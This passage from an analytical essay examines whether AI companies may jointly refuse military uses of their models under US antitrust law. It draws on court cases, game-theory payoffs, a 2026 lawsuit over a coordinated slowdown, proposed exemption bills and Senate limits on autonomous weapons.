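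The four AI companies would therefore struggle to defend their pact by arguing that competition for military contracts leads to unsafe weapons. They might have more success with a shared technical standard, because the engineers' case left room for rules that help a market work. For example, they could agree on how to test whether a model can tell a soldier from a civilian, but each company would remain free to decide what to sell, so any of them could still supply the weapon.

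In the third case, dental insurers wanted dentists to send X-rays with their claims so they could check whether treatments were necessary. A group of dentists in Indiana agreed not to send them. The dentists argued that an insurer who looked only at an X-ray might refuse to pay for treatment a patient needed. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against the dentists, holding that competitors could not jointly withhold something customers wanted on the ground that the customers would use it unwisely.

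The AI companies would be in an uncomfortably similar position, since they too would be withholding a service because they distrust what the customer would do with it. But the Court looked at the effects of the dentists' agreement and the reasons for it, instead of condemning it automatically as it later did the lawyers' agreement. The AI companies might therefore at least get a chance to argue about the effects of their own agreement and their reasons for it.

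### Political boycotts and joint lobbying

In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality. The merchants sued for their losses. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott.

The lawyers in Washington tried to rely on this judgment, but the Court rejected the comparison because the Mississippi boycotters had sought no special advantage for themselves, whereas the lawyers wanted higher fees. The Free Speech Center also attributes the different results to the boycotts' goals. The AI companies could argue that they resemble the boycotters more than the lawyers did, because they are giving up money for a principle.

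But the Mississippi boycotters were also customers, and the Court has said First Amendment protection does not extend to business competitors who stand to profit from less competition. In the earlier four-company example, each company gets 60 from a joint refusal and only 50 if all of them sell. If the 60 comes from customers who trust the companies more, the pact protects their income. If it reflects only the value they place on following their conscience, they have a better claim to First Amendment protection. A real company would probably have both motives, and it's not clear how a court would separate them.

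Competitors have much more freedom to act together when they ask the government for something. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for railways that had campaigned together for laws to hurt the trucking industry, and a 1965 judgment confirmed the principle, now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. The four AI companies could jointly lobby Congress to ban autonomous weapons, but they could not safely make a joint refusal to supply the Pentagon until Congress did so. The lawyers had argued that their boycott was a way of seeking a new law, but the Court answered that the boycott would have restrained trade just as much if no law had followed.

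Courts have extended the same protection to litigation. Antitrust law therefore permits the joint briefs supporting Apple in 2016 and the joint campaign for transparency reports, but a joint promise to refuse a sale could violate it.

### How a court might treat the pact

A court would probably examine the AI pact's effects instead of condemning it automatically, because the pact would not fix a price. The companies could then point out that the Pentagon had other suppliers. This defense would be strongest if those suppliers could do the job, but then the pact would achieve nothing. If they couldn't, the government could show that the pact had deprived it of something it wanted to buy.

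The companies would more likely lose than win, because the main defense they would raise failed in the engineers' and dentists' cases. They might still win, because none of these five judgments covers competitors who turn down business at a loss to themselves.

The president commands the military and also appoints the leaders of the Justice Department and the FTC, which enforce federal antitrust law. An administration that wanted to end the pact could sue the companies itself and claim three times any damages the government suffered as a buyer. Because of that risk, a company's lawyer could advise against signing even without being sure that the pact was illegal.

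### The dispute over slowing AI development

In September 2026 the same companies faced an antitrust suit over a different kind of cooperation. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They argued that the companies had made an illegal agreement, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

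The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence of an agreement seems to be mostly public, and includes a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If a court accepted such evidence as proof of an agreement, companies would have to be more careful about endorsing each other's red lines.

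Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He wrote that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and that the government would not need to take part in them. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

Their disagreement is partly about how much the law already allows. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Justice Department and the FTC could clarify this in their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they were revising in July for the first time since 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

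The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI needed special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported on 17 November that most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert cited the engineers' case and doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition at all. Another warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

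Officials also doubted the companies' motives. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the administration described the companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That objection is reasonable for a slowdown, because established companies would gain if newcomers could not catch up. It is weaker for a limit on military use, because newcomers could take the contracts that established companies refused.

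The suit, the waiver and the Chamber's question all concern the speed of AI development, not what customers may do with a finished model. A ChatGPT subscriber would have trouble showing harm from a pact on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon would not.

### A bill to exempt some safety agreements

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, deployment or use of AI to reduce certain security risks. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

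The bill allows agreements about use, which the four companies need, but its list of risks does not mention conventional autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The list does include AI that substantially helps someone develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, without specifying whose weapons. Companies could therefore argue that the bill lets them jointly refuse to help the Pentagon with cyberattacks, but they would have a much weaker case for refusing to help it with armed drones. They might cite another item, which covers AI that escapes the oversight of the people responsible for it, but a weapon that its commander deliberately set to operate on its own would hardly fit.

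Companies using the exemption would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. The Attorney General could still get an injunction by showing that their agreement was likely to increase security risks overall. An administration could easily argue this about an agreement not to supply its army.

Industry groups supported the bill in July, in statements published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). A House amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) contained a similar exemption, with notice to the FTC as well. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

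### How the net-zero alliances lost their members

The threat of an antitrust case can break up a coalition long before any court rules. In 2020 and 2021, asset managers, banks and insurers formed alliances whose members promised to cut the emissions linked to their business to net zero by 2050. Each member set its own targets, but critics in the US argued that the members were collectively boycotting fossil fuel companies.

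Munich Re left the insurers' alliance in March 2023, saying that insurers could do little together without "material antitrust risks". In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general sent the members a letter demanding documents and warning that they might be breaking the law. AXA, Allianz, Swiss Re and others left within weeks. The alliance stopped requiring members to set targets that summer and closed in April 2024.

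The six largest US banks left the banking alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, and the alliance shut down in October 2025. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming that the three firms had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. BlackRock left the asset managers' alliance in January 2025, and that alliance suspended its work a few days later.

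Antitrust was probably not the only reason members left. The banks left just before a president hostile to climate policy took office, and some members may have found their promises more expensive than they expected. The evidence that antitrust mattered is strongest for the insurers, because Munich Re gave it as its reason and most of the others left soon after the attorneys general wrote to them.

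Like the four AI companies, the alliances' members had made a voluntary promise, competed with each other, and could face lawsuits from officials who disliked the promise. But each insurer could keep its own climate targets even if others left, and several companies said they would. An AI company that left a joint refusal, by contrast, could take the contract and make the others' refusal pointless.

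### Public commitments and conditional pledges

Each AI company can still promise on its own not to supply its AI for a particular use. This is legally much safer than a pact, and a company that breaks its promise loses some trust. In the earlier example, a company that accepts alone gets 200 and one that keeps refusing gets 60, so the promise would deter a company from accepting alone only if breaking it led to a loss of more than 140.

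Under a weaker commitment, three of the four companies can keep their promises while the state still gets everything it wants from the fourth. This can happen if a company that breaks its promise loses 120, whatever the others do. One company still gains by accepting, since it gets 80 instead of 60. The other three then do better by refusing, because each would gain at most 100 by joining the first company and would lose 120 for breaking its promise.

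Public commitments also fail when companies change them, as Google did in 2025, or word them so loosely that they can still sign the contract. Companies don't have to make these commitments at all.

A conditional pledge binds a company only if others make it too. In the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, member states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the US national popular vote, but only once enough states have joined to decide the election. In an assurance game, such a pledge removes the main danger, which is refusing alone, because no company has to refuse until all the others have promised to.

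In a prisoner's dilemma, the pledge also needs a penalty. Each company could deposit 150 with a third party and lose it if it supplied the forbidden use. A company that accepted alone would then earn 200 − 150 = 50, less than the 60 it would earn if all refused. Signing would also be safe, because if any company stayed out, the pledge would lapse and the signatories would get their deposits back.

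However, one company that doesn't care about the limit can make this scheme fail by not signing. xAI, which never publicly objected to "any lawful use", would probably have had little reason to join. The other three could agree to go ahead without it, but it would then take the whole contract. A large enough fine on companies that refuse would also defeat the scheme, because none of them would then want to sign.

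The conditional pledge also has the worst legal problem of the alternatives. A company that promises to refuse if its rivals do is proposing an agreement, and a rival that signs the pledge has accepted that agreement. The lawyers in Washington had signed a similar conditional promise, a petition saying they would take no new cases unless their pay went up.

### Equal terms, audits and staff pressure

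A customer can offer all its suppliers the same contract without any agreement among them. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and said it hoped Anthropic and others would consider them. In the earlier example, equal treatment made it nearly four times as expensive for a state to be sure of all four companies. Equal terms could also stop a state from using one company's weaker limits to press the next for concessions.

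But equal terms help the companies only if the terms contain a real limit. Emil Michael of the Pentagon also wanted the same terms for all companies, but he wanted those terms to be "any lawful use". A state that needs only one supplier can offer every company the same contract and wait for the first to sign. OpenAI's request seems to have had little effect on Google's contract, which Axios reported was more permissive than OpenAI's. Most of the contracts are secret, so the companies could not easily check whether they were getting the same terms. The Pentagon could solve that by publishing a standard clause.

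OpenAI wrote in March that the department planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials. The department could use the group to set common limits, since as a buyer it can decide what to ask for. If the companies used the group to agree among themselves on what to refuse, the department's presence would not necessarily protect them from an antitrust case.

Outside audits would help companies find out sooner whether a rival was supplying AI for a forbidden use. Slow detection made a joint refusal harder to sustain in the repeated game, so audits could sustain one among companies that were fairly but not extremely patient.

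The auditors would need access to classified networks, which only the government can grant. The Global Network Initiative's assessments have the same weakness, because secrecy orders can stop a company from discussing the cases that matter most. An audit also cannot punish a company that defects, and proof that one company has accepted the government's terms gives the others a reason to follow.

Staff pressure makes it harder for a company to accept a use the government wants, and it doesn't require companies to agree on anything. But it would have to be strong at every company able to provide AI for that use, and the employees' letters of 2026 came mostly from two companies.

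Employees who organise across several companies probably face less antitrust risk than their employers would, since the law largely exempts workers who combine over their own pay and conditions. Workers who refuse work for political reasons have less legal protection. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a dockworkers' union had conducted an illegal secondary boycott under labour law by refusing to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan.

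### Limits set by Congress

If Congress banned the Pentagon from using AI in a particular way, no supplier could win a contract by allowing that use. The companies could also lobby together for the ban.

Senate Democrats started drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance within weeks of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). They hoped to put the limits in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Congress has to pass this Pentagon policy bill every year, so supporters of a limit don't have to get a separate bill through both chambers.

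The most detailed limits are in the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. They largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the draft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them.

| Subject | What the Senate committee's text would do |
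|---|---|
| Human role | Require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force |
| Design | Require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe that allows manual control |
| Records | Require systems to keep the data and logic behind each choice of target, and set up a database of failures and near misses |
| Testing | Write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and make its testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions |
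| Nuclear weapons | Forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one |
| Domestic surveillance | Offer less specific protection than other Democratic proposals |

This text is much looser than Anthropic's ban. It would allow lethal autonomous weapons, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Its only outright prohibition concerns a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a bill on 2 June that would also have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out.

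The text would still strengthen some existing contracts. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons, for example, depends mostly on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. A statute requiring supervision and a manual override, which only Congress could change, would give OpenAI a firmer basis for objecting.

Much would depend on the testing office, because Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are unreliable. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so it might struggle to check a growing number of AI weapons. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would also still be vague in a statute, as it was in the directive, although the design requirements make it somewhat more definite.

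Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a more precise test. The group's "five-second rule" is meant to give a human operator at least a few seconds to think before an AI weapon attacks, Axios reported in April. Officials could check such a rule much more easily than they could judge what is appropriate. But it might make some weapons useless, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles may not have five seconds to wait.

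The surveillance provisions matter more to the dispute with Anthropic, whose last talks with the Pentagon broke down over data that agencies buy. Unless the final law covers such purchases, an analyst could probably still use a model to profile Americans from commercial location records if the model supplier's contract allowed every lawful use.

Another proposal, a bill that Banks and Gillibrand introduced in October, would regulate the contractors themselves. It would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet certain other conditions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that these companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who can access their models, and any worrying model behaviour. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft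 of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

This would help the Pentagon judge whether it can trust a supplier, and trust was one of its complaints about Anthropic. But the duties Vincent describes are all ones that companies would owe the department. None would require the department to tell a company, or the public, how the military was using a model.

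The defence bill was unfinished in mid-October. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its version on 4 June (Roll Call, 2026, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*), and the full House had passed one by the end of July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). The Senate's text was still the committee version on 15 October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' texts in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits.

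The House and Senate must agree on a single text, and they may want different things. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee included sections on updating the policy for autonomous systems and on reporting AI incidents, but also one on deploying AI models rapidly. The negotiations could weaken or remove the Senate's limits.

A law would answer the Pentagon's strongest objection to company red lines, because elected representatives in Congress would set the limits. It would also make some refusals harder to defend. If Congress expressly allowed autonomous weapons that met certain conditions, a company that refused to supply them would be rejecting Congress's decision. Companies that had signed an "any lawful use" clause would have agreed to whatever Congress allowed, and a later Congress could allow more.

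A permissive law would not end the competition between suppliers either. The Pentagon could still offer a contract for any use the law allowed, and a company that refused could still lose the contract to a rival.
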